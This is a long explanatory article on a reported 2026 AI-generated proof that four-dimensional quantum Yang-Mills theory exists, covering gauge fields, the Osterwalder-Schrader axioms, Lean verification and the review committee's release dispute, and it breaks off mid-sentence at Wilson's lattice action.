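# How OpenAI's 2026 Proof Constructs Four-Dimensional Quantum Yang-Mills Theory

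## The existence problem and what OpenAI released

Yang-Mills theory is a type of field theory that describes three of the four fundamental forces: electromagnetism, the weak force, and the strong force that binds quarks into protons and neutrons. Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote it down in 1954. Its quantum version underlies the Standard Model of particle physics, and its predictions have agreed with accelerator experiments for half a century. But until 2026, nobody had proved that the quantum theory exists as a mathematical object in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). On 26 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a proof. Five physicists, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, checked the theorem and released the material during November.

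The physics blogger 4gravitons (2026), in *Yang-Mills Exists*, attributes the doubt about whether Yang-Mills theory exists to the shortcuts physicists take to get a usable theory. Well-tested approximations and computer simulations cover nearly everything physicists want to know, but nobody had stated the theory without those approximations, in terms of axioms that it provably satisfies.

Yang knew about this gap from the start. In a 2019 interview retold in DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), he recalled that the 1954 equations seemed to predict charged particles without mass, which had not been observed in nature. Wolfgang Pauli had found similar equations earlier and left them unpublished for that reason. Yang and Mills published anyway, partly because the equations were beautiful and partly because field theory itself still had no exact mathematical description. They thought a better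 understanding of field theory might one day resolve the objection.

### The gauge field and its action

Electromagnetism is the simplest case. The quantum wave of a charged particle has a phase at every point of spacetime, an angle like the position of a clock hand. DoNews compares the phases to clocks in different cities. Moving every clock forward by an hour leaves the time differences unchanged, but if each city resets its clock independently, a traveller from Beijing arrives in Japan with the wrong time. Each point can still have its own phase setting if another field, called the gauge field, specifies how to convert that setting into the one at a neighbouring point.

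In electromagnetism the gauge field consists of four numbers $A_\mu(x)$ at each point $x$, one for each direction $\mu$. Turning the clock at $x$ by an angle $\lambda(x)$ changes $A_\mu$ into $A_\mu + \partial_\mu\lambda$, where $\partial_\mu$ is the rate of change in direction $\mu$. So $A$ itself depends on arbitrary choices. Its curvature does not:

$$F_{\mu\nu} = \partial_\mu A_\nu - \partial_\nu A_\mu .$$

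$F$ measures the mismatch a clock picks up when carried round a tiny closed loop. The $\lambda$ terms cancel because the order of the two derivatives doesn't matter. The six independent components of $F$ are the components of the electric and magnetic fields.

Yang and Mills replaced the angle with an element of a larger group, the gauge group $G$. For the strong force $G$ is SU(3), a group of three-by-three complex matrices; the smallest interesting example is SU(2). Now $A_\mu(x)$ is a matrix too, with three independent components for SU(2) and eight for SU(3), one for each of the eight gluons that carry the strong force. Matrices, unlike angles, give different results when one multiplies them in a different order, and the curvature needs an extra term to account for this:

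$$F_{\mu\nu} = \partial_\mu A_\nu - \partial_\nu A_\mu + [A_\mu, A_\nu], \qquad [A_\mu, A_\nu] = A_\mu A_\nu - A_\nu A_\mu .$$

The Yang-Mills action is a single number that measures the total curvature of a field:

$$S(A) = -\frac{1}{2g^2}\int \mathrm{tr}\,(F_{\mu\nu}F_{\mu\nu})\, d^4x .$$

Here one sums over $\mu$ and $\nu$, tr is the matrix trace, and the coupling $g$ sets the strength of the interaction. The minus sign makes $S$ positive because, in the usual convention, the squares of the matrices $F_{\mu\nu}$ have negative trace. This is pure Yang-Mills theory, the theory of the gauge field without quarks or other matter.

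All the difficulty comes from the commutator $[A_\mu, A_\nu]$. If one measures $A$ in units of $g$ and multiplies out the square, the action takes the schematic form

$$S \sim \int \left[(\partial A)^2 + g\,A^2\,\partial A + g^2 A^4\right] d^4x .$$

Electromagnetism has only the first term. Its equations are linear, so two waves pass through each other unchanged. Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, gives the example of two crossing beams of light, whose photons carry the electromagnetic force but have no electric charge and so do not act on each other directly. Quantum effects do allow a rare scattering of light by light. Gluons, however, carry the charge that their own force acts on, so they interact with each other directly. The cubic and quartic terms in the formula describe these interactions, which involve three or four gluons at a time and occur even without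 quarks.

### Why the path integral is not yet a definition

In classical physics the field obeys equations that make the action stationary. In the quantum theory every possible field contributes. Physicists usually begin by making time imaginary, which turns the quantum amplitudes into positive weights and the theory into a recipe for averages over random fields. In this Euclidean theory, the average of a quantity $O$ is

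$$\langle O\rangle = \frac{1}{Z}\int O(A)\,e^{-S(A)}\,\mathcal{D}A, \qquad Z = \int e^{-S(A)}\,\mathcal{D}A, \qquad \mathcal{D}A = \prod_{x,\mu,a} dA^a_\mu(x),$$

where $a$ runs over the components of the matrix. If $O$ is a product of field quantities at several points, its average is a correlation function, and the correlation functions together contain the physics.

With finitely many variables, we can follow this recipe by weighting ordinary volume by $e^{-S}$ and dividing by the total, if the total is finite. But spacetime has infinitely many points, so $\mathcal{D}A$ would have to be a volume in a space with infinitely many directions, and no useful volume of that kind exists. In such a space, a ball of radius 1 contains infinitely many balls of radius 1/4, one centred at a distance of 1/2 along each axis. These small balls do not overlap, since their centres are about 0.71 apart, and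 they have equal volume, because shifting a region should not change its volume. So either the large ball has infinite volume or each small ball has volume zero. In the second case the whole space also has volume zero, since a countable collection of small balls covers it.

The combination $e^{-S}\mathcal{D}A$ can still make sense when neither factor does on its own, as in electromagnetism without charges. There the action is quadratic, so each wavelength fluctuates independently and follows a bell curve. Mathematicians know how to combine infinitely many independent bell curves into one probability distribution.

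The cubic and quartic terms spoil this. Take the quadratic theory and ask how strongly one component of the field fluctuates at a single point. In a standard choice of gauge, counting only waves with wavenumber $k$ up to a limit $\Lambda$, the mean square is

$$\int_{|k|<\Lambda}\frac{d^4k}{(2\pi)^4}\,\frac{1}{k^2} = \frac{\Lambda^2}{16\pi^2}.$$

Halving the shortest wavelength quadruples the answer, which becomes infinite if there is no shortest wavelength. A typical field is then so rough that it has no value at a point, only averages over small regions. The Yang-Mills action contains products such as $A^4$ at a point, which have no meaning for such a field. One therefore cannot construct the full theory by simply multiplying the quadratic theory's probability distribution by the exponential of the remaining terms.

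There are two lesser problems. Infinitely many fields $A$ differ only by a choice of gauge and describe the same physical situation, so the integral counts each situation infinitely often. Spacetime is also infinite, so the integral in $S$ runs over an infinite volume, which requires a separate limit.

The usual remedy is a cutoff, a temporary change to the theory that removes arbitrarily short distances. One replaces spacetime with a lattice of small cells, where everything is finite, and then shrinks the cells while adjusting $g$. Simulations can stop once the cells are small enough for the purpose, but a proof of existence has to show that the averages approach definite, sensible values as the cell size goes to zero. Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*, reports that OpenAI's proof takes this route, and that earlier attempts ran into serious trouble in passing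 from the lattice to continuous spacetime.

### The two halves of the Clay problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this problem one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. In the official description, *Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2000), Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten ask for a proof that, for every compact simple gauge group $G$, a non-trivial quantum Yang-Mills theory exists on four-dimensional space $\mathbb{R}^4$ and has a mass gap $\Delta > 0$. SU(2) and SU(3) are compact and simple, but the group of phases in electromagnetism is not simple in the sense they intend.

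The first half of the problem is to prove that the theory exists. Jaffe and Witten require it to satisfy axioms at least as strong as the standard ones for quantum fields. The theory must also be "non-trivial", which rules out a limit in which the interaction vanishes and only free particles remain.

The second half, the mass gap, is the claim that every state other than the vacuum has an energy of at least $\Delta$. This bears on the objection that stopped Pauli, because a theory with a mass gap has no massless particles, even if the classical equations suggest that it should.

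OpenAI's theorem concerns the first half. It does not prove a mass gap, and the prize requires both.

Even the first half seemed to some an awkward target for AI. The blogger 4gravitons had not expected AI to turn to it so soon, because of disagreement within the field rather than the problem's difficulty. From the outside, researchers seemed to work from so many rival assumptions that one person might believe the problem solved while another found the same solution worthless. Someone would have to persuade people that a particular kind of construction counts. The reviewers later spent much of their time on this issue.

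### The announcement and the closed review

On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented three results: one in harmonic analysis that includes the Kakeya conjecture, one in complexity theory that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and one in quantum field theory. The company described the manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as shepherds, who would organize groups to work out what the results mean. According to DoNews, the shepherds were also to verify the proofs, check how they drew on earlier work, and decide how to publish. The experts for each field recommended a different way to release the material.

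In physics, the claim went well beyond pure Yang-Mills theory. The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara, where Gross works, announced the review in its *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* and described the subject as the existence of quantum chromodynamics (the theory of quarks and gluons) and completions of the Standard Model, with the existence of Yang-Mills theory as a subproblem. The committee took up that subproblem first. According to Antipov's November report, the model produced its initial proof in September and OpenAI finished the formal verification in October.

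Gross shared the 2004 Nobel Prize for the discovery of asymptotic freedom, the weakening of the Yang-Mills coupling at shorter distances. The other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe co-wrote the Clay description and is a leading figure in the rigorous construction of quantum fields. It would be hard to find a better-placed judge of the central question, whether the construction counts as quantum Yang-Mills theory. Douglas has followed progress on the problem for about twenty years. 4gravitons knew of no direct connection between Klebanov or Nekrasov and the problem, but called them mathematically savvy physicists.

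Lausson (2026), in *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique*, reported on 27 October that only these five people had permission to read the proof. The secrecy also mattered to competitors. Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been using AI tools on the same problem and had posted their unfinished work online. 4gravitons notes that OpenAI's rough timeline puts its own result before that posting, though the company had revealed little else about how it reached the result.

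In its second statement, on 3 November, the committee wrote that it was checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean proof of pure Yang-Mills theory matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026). It hoped to release the Lean proof the following week and promised a full day's notice of any release. Two days later, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) attributed the promise to pressure from mathematicians and added that the 1,147-page informal proof would have to wait.

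### What a Lean check settles

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. One writes a statement and its proof as code, and a small program at the core of the system, the kernel, checks every step. A very simple example is

`theorem swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The statement that $a+b=b+a$ for whole numbers comes before the `:=`, and the proof comes after it. Here the proof is just a reference to an earlier theorem in Lean's library. A long proof may depend on many thousands of earlier theorems, but the kernel treats them all the same way.

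Formal verification is useful when an argument is too long for anyone to check with confidence. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the example of Harald Helfgott, who in 2013 announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages, and a formal verification arrived only in November 2026. Writing the code for a formal proof by hand takes a lot of time and expertise, and AI systems became good at it only in the summer of 2026. Early that September, Anthropic announced that a swarm of agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in some 13 million lines. This makes it less surprising that OpenAI could have a new proof in September and a formal version in October.

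A few things still need checking after Lean accepts a proof, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains them in connection with a different set of AI proofs. Lean's standard library rests on three axioms, and a file that declares another assumes something it ought to prove. The keyword `sorry` lets an author skip a step, which leaves everything that depends on that step unproved. Certain commands hand part of the checking to the compiler, so readers have to trust more code. All of these are easy to find.

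The last item is harder. The kernel guarantees that the proof proves the statement in the file, but only a person can judge whether that statement is the one in the headline. Suppose someone formalizes Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number above 1. The conjecture now has a one-line proof: 4 is 2 + 2, and any larger even number $n$ is 3 plus the odd number $n-3$. Lean will accept this proof of a true theorem, but the theorem is not Goldbach's conjecture. A mathematician would spot the error in this one-line definition in seconds. The definition of "quantum Yang-Mills theory" is far longer, and before this proof there was no accepted construction to compare it with.

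### The release and the dispute over delay

Antipov dates the committee's positive assessment to 10 November. The committee concluded that the model had rigorously constructed pure Yang-Mills theory in four dimensions, and it published the Lean code for others to examine. The reviewers had run the code and checked its statements and dependencies. They left open some questions, including whether the infinite-volume limit is unique. They also admitted that they did not fully understand the proof, even after using OpenAI's own model Astra to help them read the code, and it was some time before anyone could explain which of the proof's ideas were new.

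Some mathematicians had objected to the closed procedure throughout. On 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) answered them and abandoned the procedure in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, their fourth statement under that title. They wrote that they had neither expected nor asked for OpenAI's claim, and thought it their duty to check it before passing it on, as they would with anyone's. They found that OpenAI's first formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang-Mills theory, though the construction passed the stronger tests that the committee then devised. They also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work on which it rests. They proposed a short, fixed holding period for such material, and compared it to the few days that the preprint server arXiv holds submissions for moderation.

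This argument supports checking more strongly than it supports secrecy. Outside experts with access to the code on 26 October might have found the same weakness, perhaps sooner, and a label reading "unassessed" would have warned everyone else. But headlines about a solved problem spread faster than labels, and for about two weeks the public would have had a formal theorem that fell short of the claim. The committee nevertheless conceded that a group that applies a policy of delay should not also set it. The physics community had not yet discussed the matter, and until it does, the committee will not withhold anything.

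It therefore released everything it still had, thirty days after the announcement. The public collection, on the code-hosting site GitHub, now contains:

- the Lean code for the existence of pure Yang-Mills theory, which the committee has assessed;
- the informal proof, a write-up in ordinary mathematical prose, which Lausson put at 1,147 pages;
- the other Lean and informal proofs that OpenAI had sent by then, where the company's wider claims about quarks and the Standard Model belong.

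The committee marked each item in the November 25 batch as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew of. It said publication was not an endorsement and its assessments would follow. It has also received several submissions on four-dimensional Yang-Mills theory from other authors, who can still publish them at any time.

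## What a quantum field theory must satisfy to exist

To prove that a mathematical object exists, one lists the properties it must have and then produces something that has them. The classic list for quantum fields goes back to Arthur Wightman's work in the 1950s. It concerns the Wightman functions

$$W_n(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\langle \varphi(x_1)\cdots\varphi(x_n)\rangle ,$$

which are vacuum averages of products of a field $\varphi$ at $n$ points of ordinary spacetime, with real time. Kravchuk, Qiao and Rychkov (2021), in *Distributions in CFT II. Minkowski Space*, go through the conditions in detail. For a field with a single component they amount to this:

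- Temperedness: $W_n$ may be infinite at particular points, but it has a finite average against any smooth, rapidly decaying weight (a "test function").
- Relativistic invariance: shifting, rotating or boosting all the points together changes nothing.
- Spectral condition: every state that the fields create from the vacuum has energy $E\ge|\mathbf p|$, where $\mathbf p$ is its momentum and the speed of light is 1. No observer, however fast, sees a negative energy.
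- Local commutativity: two neighbouring fields in the product can trade places if no signal could pass between their points.
- Positivity: every state that one builds by applying fields to the vacuum has a non-negative squared length. Quantum mechanics turns squared lengths into probabilities.
- Clustering: if some of the points move far away from the others in a spacelike direction, the average of the product approaches the product of the two averages.

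By Wightman's reconstruction theorem, set out in *Haag's theorem in renormalised quantum field theories* (2016), functions with the first five properties always come from a field that acts on a Hilbert space, the space of quantum states. Clustering also ensures that there is only one vacuum.

The path integral, however, gives Euclidean correlation functions, also called Schwinger functions after Julian Schwinger. By the late 1950s physicists knew how to get from Wightman functions to Schwinger functions, but not when they could go back. Jaffe (2018), in *Reflection Positivity Then and Now*, quotes Schwinger telling Pauli at a 1958 conference that it was "completely open" when a Euclidean theory gives a sensible theory in real time. In 1972 Edward Nelson found a strong sufficient condition, but nobody had verified it for the interacting fields then known, even in two dimensions. That summer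 Jaffe, who later served on the committee that reviewed OpenAI's proof, tried during a drive to persuade his postdoc Robert Schrader that Nelson had left something to discover. About a week later Schrader and another postdoc, Konrad Osterwalder, found the condition now called reflection positivity.

### The five Euclidean axioms

In *Axioms for Euclidean Green's Functions* (1973), Osterwalder and Schrader put five conditions on the Schwinger functions $S_n(x_1,\dots,x_n)$. Each point is written as $x=(t,\mathbf x)$, where $t$ is Euclidean time, and $T$ denotes real time.

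Regularity allows $S_n$ to blow up when two points approach each other, but no faster than some inverse power of the distance, and to grow no faster than a power at large distances. Its behavior exactly at coinciding points doesn't matter, because two sets of Schwinger functions that differ only there lead to the same Wightman functions. This axiom was supposed to give temperedness in real time, but it turned out to be too weak for that.

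Euclidean invariance means that shifting or rotating all the points in four dimensions leaves $S_n$ unchanged. Rotations that mix time with a space direction become the boosts of special relativity. Take

$$t'=t\cos\theta-x\sin\theta$$

and substitute $t=iT$ and $\theta=i\eta$. The result is $T'=T\cosh\eta-x\sinh\eta$, which is the Lorentz transformation. A lattice breaks this symmetry, so a proof that starts from one has to recover it in the limit. If the recovery fails, something still survives. As *A PDE construction of the Euclidean $\Phi^4_3$ quantum field theory* (2018) points out, invariance under time shifts alone, with the other axioms, gives a quantum theory with a proper time evolution, though possibly not a relativistic one.

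Reflection positivity is the axiom without an obvious ancestor in Wightman's list. Let $F$ be any combination of products of fields at positive times, and let $\Theta F$ be its mirror image, with every $t$ replaced by $-t$ and every coefficient by its complex conjugate. Then

$$\langle(\Theta F)\,F\rangle\ge 0 .$$

The average of $(\Theta F)F$ can be negative, unlike that of $|F|^2$, because $(\Theta F)F$ multiplies a quantity by its mirror image at other times. A field that tends to take opposite values at mirrored times would make the average negative. The axiom therefore excludes many valid probability distributions. In real time, it gives positive probabilities and, together with the previous two axioms, non-negative energies.

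Symmetry lets one permute the points of $S_n$ freely, as is automatic for averages of ordinary random numbers. In real time it yields local commutativity, which may seem odd, because quantum operators do not generally commute. The free massless field shows how this works. Its Schwinger function is $1/4\pi^2(t^2+\mathbf x^2)$, which continues to

$$W_2=\frac{1}{4\pi^2\left(\mathbf x^2-(T-i\epsilon)^2\right)},\qquad \epsilon\to0^+ .$$

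Exchanging the two fields changes the sign of $\epsilon$. If $|\mathbf x|>|T|$, no signal can connect the points, the denominator stays away from zero, and the sign makes no difference in the limit. If $|T|>|\mathbf x|$, the two formulas can differ, because their limits approach the light-cone singularity from different sides when we average over test functions that reach it.

Clustering has nearly the same form in both lists. In the Euclidean version, one group of points moves away in a purely spatial direction. The axiom does not specify how fast the correlations must approach the product of averages, and the massless field just mentioned satisfies it even though its correlations fall only as $1/|\mathbf x|^2$. Osterwalder and Schrader remark that exponentially fast clustering is equivalent to a mass gap. A theory can therefore satisfy all five axioms with or without a mass gap.

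### From random fields to a Hilbert space

The reconstruction begins with the quantities $F$ at positive times. Use reflection positivity to define an inner product between them,

$$(F,G)=\langle(\Theta F)\,G\rangle .$$

Some non-zero $F$ have length zero. If we treat these as zero and add the missing limits, we get a Hilbert space, in which the constant $F=1$ is the vacuum. This space is far smaller than the space of all random quantities, because two quantities count as the same state if multiplying each by any given mirrored quantity gives the same average.

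Next comes the energy. Let $U_s$ shift every field in $F$ later by an amount $s\ge0$, which keeps it at positive times. By translation invariance, shifting $G$ later has the same effect on the inner product as shifting $F$ later, because the reflection turns the second shift round. So $(F,U_sG)=(U_sF,G)$. Schwarz's inequality then gives

$$\|U_sF\|^2=(F,U_{2s}F)\le\|F\|\,\|U_{2s}F\| .$$

Apply the same inequality to $U_{2s}F$, then to $U_{4s}F$, and so on. After $n$ rounds,

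$$\|U_sF\|\le\|F\|^{\,1-2^{-n}}\;\|U_{2^ns}F\|^{\,2^{-n}} .$$

Regularity ensures that $\|U_{2^ns}F\|$ grows at most like a power of $2^ns$, and the $2^n$-th root of such a power tends to 1 as $n\to\infty$. Hence $\|U_sF\|\le\|F\|$, so Euclidean time shifts never increase a state's norm.

Operators with these properties have the form $U_s=e^{-sH}$, where $H$ is self-adjoint. $H$ is the Hamiltonian, and $e^{-iHT}$ describes evolution in real time. $U_s$ multiplies a state of energy $E$ by $e^{-sE}$, and if this factor never exceeds 1, then $E\ge0$. Osterwalder and Schrader were surprised that non-negative energy followed from their assumptions, because Wightman had to assume it.

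When the Euclidean times are in order, the Schwinger function $S_n$ depends on them only through the gaps between successive times, and each gap $t$ enters through a factor $e^{-tH}$. Replacing every $t$ with $iT$ turns the Schwinger functions into Wightman functions. Since $H$ has no negative energies, the Schwinger function is a Laplace transform in the energies, and the Wightman function is the Fourier transform of the same data. Invariance under Euclidean rotations becomes invariance under Lorentz boosts, and non-negative energy in every frame gives the full spectral condition. Osterwalder and Schrader also proved that Wightman's axioms imply theirs, and concluded that the two lists were equivalent.

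### The mistake of 1973

The last step contained an error in Lemma 8.8 of the paper, which states that if $S_n$ is a Laplace transform in each time gap separately, with the other variables averaged out, then it is a Laplace transform in all the gaps jointly. Hegerfeldt (1974), in *From Euclidean to Relativistic Fields and on the Notion of Markoff Fields*, reported that several people had found the lemma false and that Jakob Yngvason had a simple counterexample. Hegerfeldt thought the theorem would probably need an extra assumption.

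The continuation to complex times exists, but as the times become real, it might grow too fast to have finite averages against test functions. One extends the function in steps to larger regions of complex times, and the estimates use Schwarz's inequality, which bounds a correlation function by others with more points. The final estimate therefore involves correlation functions with arbitrarily many points. But the 1973 regularity axiom constrains each $S_n$ separately and allows the constants to grow arbitrarily fast with $n$.

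In a second paper, in 1975, Osterwalder and Schrader added a linear growth condition. Roughly, the constants may grow no faster than a power of $n!$, and the number of derivatives of the test function that enter the bound may grow only in proportion to $n$. *A PDE construction of the Euclidean $\Phi^4_3$ quantum field theory* uses a stronger variant by Eckmann and Epstein that is easier to read:

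$$|S_n(f_1\otimes\cdots\otimes f_n)|\le (n!)^{\beta}\prod_{i=1}^n\|f_i\|_s .$$

The left side is the average of $S_n$ against the weight $f_1(x_1)\cdots f_n(x_n)$. The exponent $\beta$ and the way of measuring the size of the $f_i$ must be the same for every $n$.

Jaffe recalls having been sure that the gap was minor. That seems right for constructing theories, since the repaired theorem still yields all of Wightman's axioms. But Hegerfeldt was also right about the extra assumption. According to *Euclidean Reconstruction in Quantum Field Theory*, the growth condition is an ad hoc addition that is sufficient for Wightman's axioms but not necessary, so the two lists of axioms are no longer equivalent. *Equivalence of the Euclidean and Wightman Field Theories* offers a revised theorem with a different extra axiom, a weak form of the spectral condition.

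How hard the condition is to check depends on the theory. *Functional Integral Construction of the Thirring model* verifies it for a two-dimensional theory of interacting fermions, with a bound that grows slightly faster than $(k!)^3$ for $k$ points. Kravchuk and colleagues, who start from general axioms for scale-invariant theories, saw no way to verify it and instead derived Wightman's conditions directly for products of up to four fields. The claim that a Yang-Mills theory "satisfies the Osterwalder-Schrader axioms" can therefore be weaker or stronger, depending on whether it includes this condition. To reach real time by the 1975 theorem, a proof must show that each correlation function has a continuum limit and also bound all of them at once.

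### Reflection positivity in two examples

A free field of mass $m$ has the propagator $1/(p^2+m^2)$, where $p$ is the four-dimensional Euclidean momentum. Set the spatial momentum to zero, so that only time remains. (For other momenta, replace $m$ by $\sqrt{m^2+\mathbf p^2}$.) The Fourier transform gives the correlation between two times a distance $\tau$ apart:

$$K(\tau)=\int\frac{dp_0}{2\pi}\,\frac{e^{ip_0\tau}}{p_0^2+m^2}=\frac{e^{-m|\tau|}}{2m} .$$

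Now take $F=\sum_i c_i\,\varphi(t_i)$ with real coefficients and positive times. The mirror image of the time $t$ is $-t$, at a distance $t+s$ from $s$, so the relevant kernel is $e^{-m(t+s)}/2m$. It factorizes into a function of $t$ times the same function of $s$, which makes the whole sum a square:

$$\langle(\Theta F)F\rangle=\sum_{i,j}c_ic_j\,\frac{e^{-m(t_i+t_j)}}{2m}=\frac{1}{2m}\Big(\sum_i c_i e^{-mt_i}\Big)^2\ge0 .$$

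The factorization also shows that the Hilbert space is small, because fields at different times give the same state up to a factor, that of a single particle at rest. Free fields are Gaussian, so positivity of the two-point function implies positivity for all products.

Suppose someone wants a smoother field and squares the propagator. In the previous section the mean square of the free field grew as $\Lambda^2$ when one included waves up to wavenumber $\Lambda$. With $1/(p^2+m^2)^2$ it grows only as $\log\Lambda$, and the new propagator still defines a perfectly good Gaussian random field. Its time kernel is

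$$K(t+s)=\frac{\big(1+m(t+s)\big)\,e^{-m(t+s)}}{4m^3} .$$

With $a=\sum_i c_ie^{-mt_i}$ and $b=\sum_i c_i\,mt_i\,e^{-mt_i}$, the sum becomes

$$\langle(\Theta F)F\rangle=\frac{a^2+2ab}{4m^3}=\frac{(a+b)^2-b^2}{4m^3},$$

which can have either sign. For instance, take the times $1/m$ and $2/m$ with coefficients $c_1=3e$ and $c_2=-2e^2$. Then $a=1$ and $b=-1$, and the squared length is $-1/4m^3$. The same $F$ in the free theory has squared length $+1/2m$. A single field $\varphi(t)$ would have passed the test here, because $K(2t)$ is always positive. Only the combination of two times exposes the failure, so one has to check every combination.

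The squared propagator is a limiting case of a standard cutoff called Pauli-Villars regularization. This subtracts the propagator of a very heavy particle of mass $M$:

$$\frac{1}{p^2+m^2}-\frac{1}{p^2+M^2}=\frac{M^2-m^2}{(p^2+m^2)(p^2+M^2)} .$$

The result falls off as $1/p^4$, which controls the behavior at short distances. But the heavy particle enters with a minus sign, so choosing the coefficients to cancel the light particle's contribution leaves a negative number. The theory with the cutoff therefore has states of negative squared length, however large $M$ is.

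A reflection-positive two-point function is a sum or integral of decaying exponentials $e^{-E|\tau|}$ with positive weights, one for each energy $E$. (Jaffe mentions that Klein and Landau connected reflection positivity with David Widder's 1930s study of such integrals.) Unless it is constant, the function has a sharp corner at $\tau=0$. A cutoff that smooths the field in continuous time rounds off this corner, so reflection positivity fails and the smoothed field does not define a quantum theory.

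Osterwalder and Schrader note that smoothing only in space preserves positivity for a large class of cutoffs, but it breaks the symmetry between time and space. Another option is a lattice, which has no continuous time to smooth. The standard lattice action for Yang-Mills theory is reflection positive.

If positivity holds at every stage, it also holds in the limit, because, as Hegerfeldt observes, a limit of non-negative numbers is non-negative. A cutoff that violates positivity can still work. For a free field, the Pauli-Villars violation disappears as $M\to\infty$. But one then needs a separate argument that positivity holds in the limit. Jaffe raises this difficulty for stochastic quantization, in which a random process in an extra, fictitious time converges to the desired Euclidean theory. For a free field, positivity fails at every finite fictitious time and holds only in the infinite-time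 limit.

### Which fields to use in a gauge theory

So far $\varphi$ has been a field with a physical meaning of its own. The gauge field $A$ has no such meaning, because it depends on an arbitrary choice at every point. Its curvature $F_{\mu\nu}$ is physical in electromagnetism, but not for SU(2) or SU(3), where a gauge transformation by a matrix $g(x)$ changes $F_{\mu\nu}(x)$ into $g(x)F_{\mu\nu}(x)g(x)^{-1}$. For SU(2), this rotates the three components of $F_{\mu\nu}$ as a three-dimensional vector. If one averages over all fields without choosing a gauge, the vectors at two different points rotate independently, so their correlation is zero.

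Physicists usually fix a gauge to avoid this, but doing so can break reflection positivity. In electromagnetism, the common Feynman gauge gives each of the four components of $A$ the propagator $1/p^2$. At spatial momentum of size $k>0$, the time kernel is $e^{-k(t+s)}/2k$, which alone would give non-negative squared lengths. But reflection in time also reverses the time component of a vector, so the kernel for $A_0$ gains a minus sign and every squared length is zero or negative. The electric field still has non-negative squared lengths, because it also changes sign under the reflection but its time derivatives contribute a second minus sign.

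The axioms therefore belong to gauge-invariant quantities. The simplest local one in Yang-Mills theory is

$$\varphi(x)=\mathrm{tr}\,F_{\mu\nu}(x)F_{\mu\nu}(x),$$

summed over $\mu$ and $\nu$. The matrices $g$ and $g^{-1}$ cancel inside the trace. This field has a single component and a value that does not depend on direction, so all five axioms apply to it exactly as they stand. The official Clay description asks for more of the same kind: a quantum field for every gauge-invariant local polynomial in $F$ and its derivatives.

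$\mathrm{tr}\,F^2$ is hard to define because, like the terms of the action, it multiplies rough fields at one point. One has to define it with a cutoff, subtract its average, rescale it if necessary, and then show that its correlation functions have a finite, non-zero limit as the cutoff is removed. Even then, the correlation of $\mathrm{tr}\,F^2$ at two points a distance $r$ apart should grow as $1/r^8$ at short distances, up to logarithms, which is far too fast to integrate over a four-dimensional ball. The Euclidean axioms allow this because they exclude coinciding points.

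Wilson loops are the main alternative. As a charge moves around a closed curve $C$, the gauge field relates its internal state at each point to its state at the next, and a matrix $U_C$ describes the total change. The trace $W(C)=\mathrm{tr}\,U_C$ is gauge invariant. On a lattice it is the trace of a product of finitely many matrices, with no infinities. Reflection positivity also makes sense for loops. It requires that any combination of loops at positive times, multiplied by the complex conjugate of its reflection, has a non-negative average. The construction of the Hilbert space and the Hamiltonian is then much the same as before.

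But a loop has no single position, and Wightman's list is about fields at points. One would have to restate regularity and locality for curves, or else shrink the loops. For a smooth field and a small square of side $\epsilon$ in the $\mu\nu$ plane,

$$W(C)\approx N+\tfrac12\,\epsilon^4\,\mathrm{tr}\,F_{\mu\nu}^2 ,$$

where $N$ is the size of the matrices and there is no sum over $\mu$ and $\nu$. So tiny loops contain the local field. In the quantum theory, extracting it means subtracting a large constant and dividing a small remainder by $\epsilon^4$, which brings back the same short-distance problem.

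The axioms contain nothing about gauge fields. A free field satisfies them, and so does Hegerfeldt's example of a random field whose values at different points are independent. For that random field, $\langle(\Theta F)F\rangle=|\langle F\rangle|^2$, which is never negative, and the other axioms hold too. But every $F$ represents a multiple of the vacuum, so the quantum theory has no other states. A lattice theory can have such a trivial continuum limit if its correlations extend over a fixed number of cells while the cells shrink. A construction is Yang-Mills theory because of how its observables are connected to the curvature of the gauge field.

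## The lattice version and its continuum limit

In 1974 Kenneth Wilson showed how to put Yang-Mills theory on a lattice without breaking its gauge symmetry. He worked directly with the rule that $A$ encodes, which converts the setting at one point into the setting at the next. Keeping the matrices $A_\mu$ at the lattice sites and replacing derivatives with differences would break the symmetry, because a gauge transformation of $A$ contains a derivative, and with differences the unwanted terms no longer cancel exactly.

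### Group elements on links

Let the sites form a hypercubic grid with spacing $a$. Each link between neighbouring sites $x$ and $y$ carries a matrix $U(x,y)$ from the gauge group $G$, and the same link in the opposite direction carries the inverse. A smooth field $A$ gives such an assignment through $U(x,x+ae_\mu)=e^{aA_\mu(x)}$, where $e_\mu$ is the unit vector in direction $\mu$. A gauge transformation picks any matrix $h(x)$ in $G$ at each site and changes the links by

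$$U(x,y)\;\to\;h(x)\,U(x,y)\,h(y)^{-1}.$$

This formula has no derivative in it, so the symmetry is exact at every spacing. In a product of links along a closed path, each $h(y)^{-1}$ cancels the $h(y)$ of the next link, and the trace removes the last pair, so Wilson loops on a lattice are exactly gauge invariant.

The smallest loops go round a single square of the grid, called a plaquette. Number the corners of a plaquette $p$ from 1 to 4 in order, and write $U_{ij}$ for the matrix on the link from corner $i$ to corner $j$. Wilson built the action from these loops:

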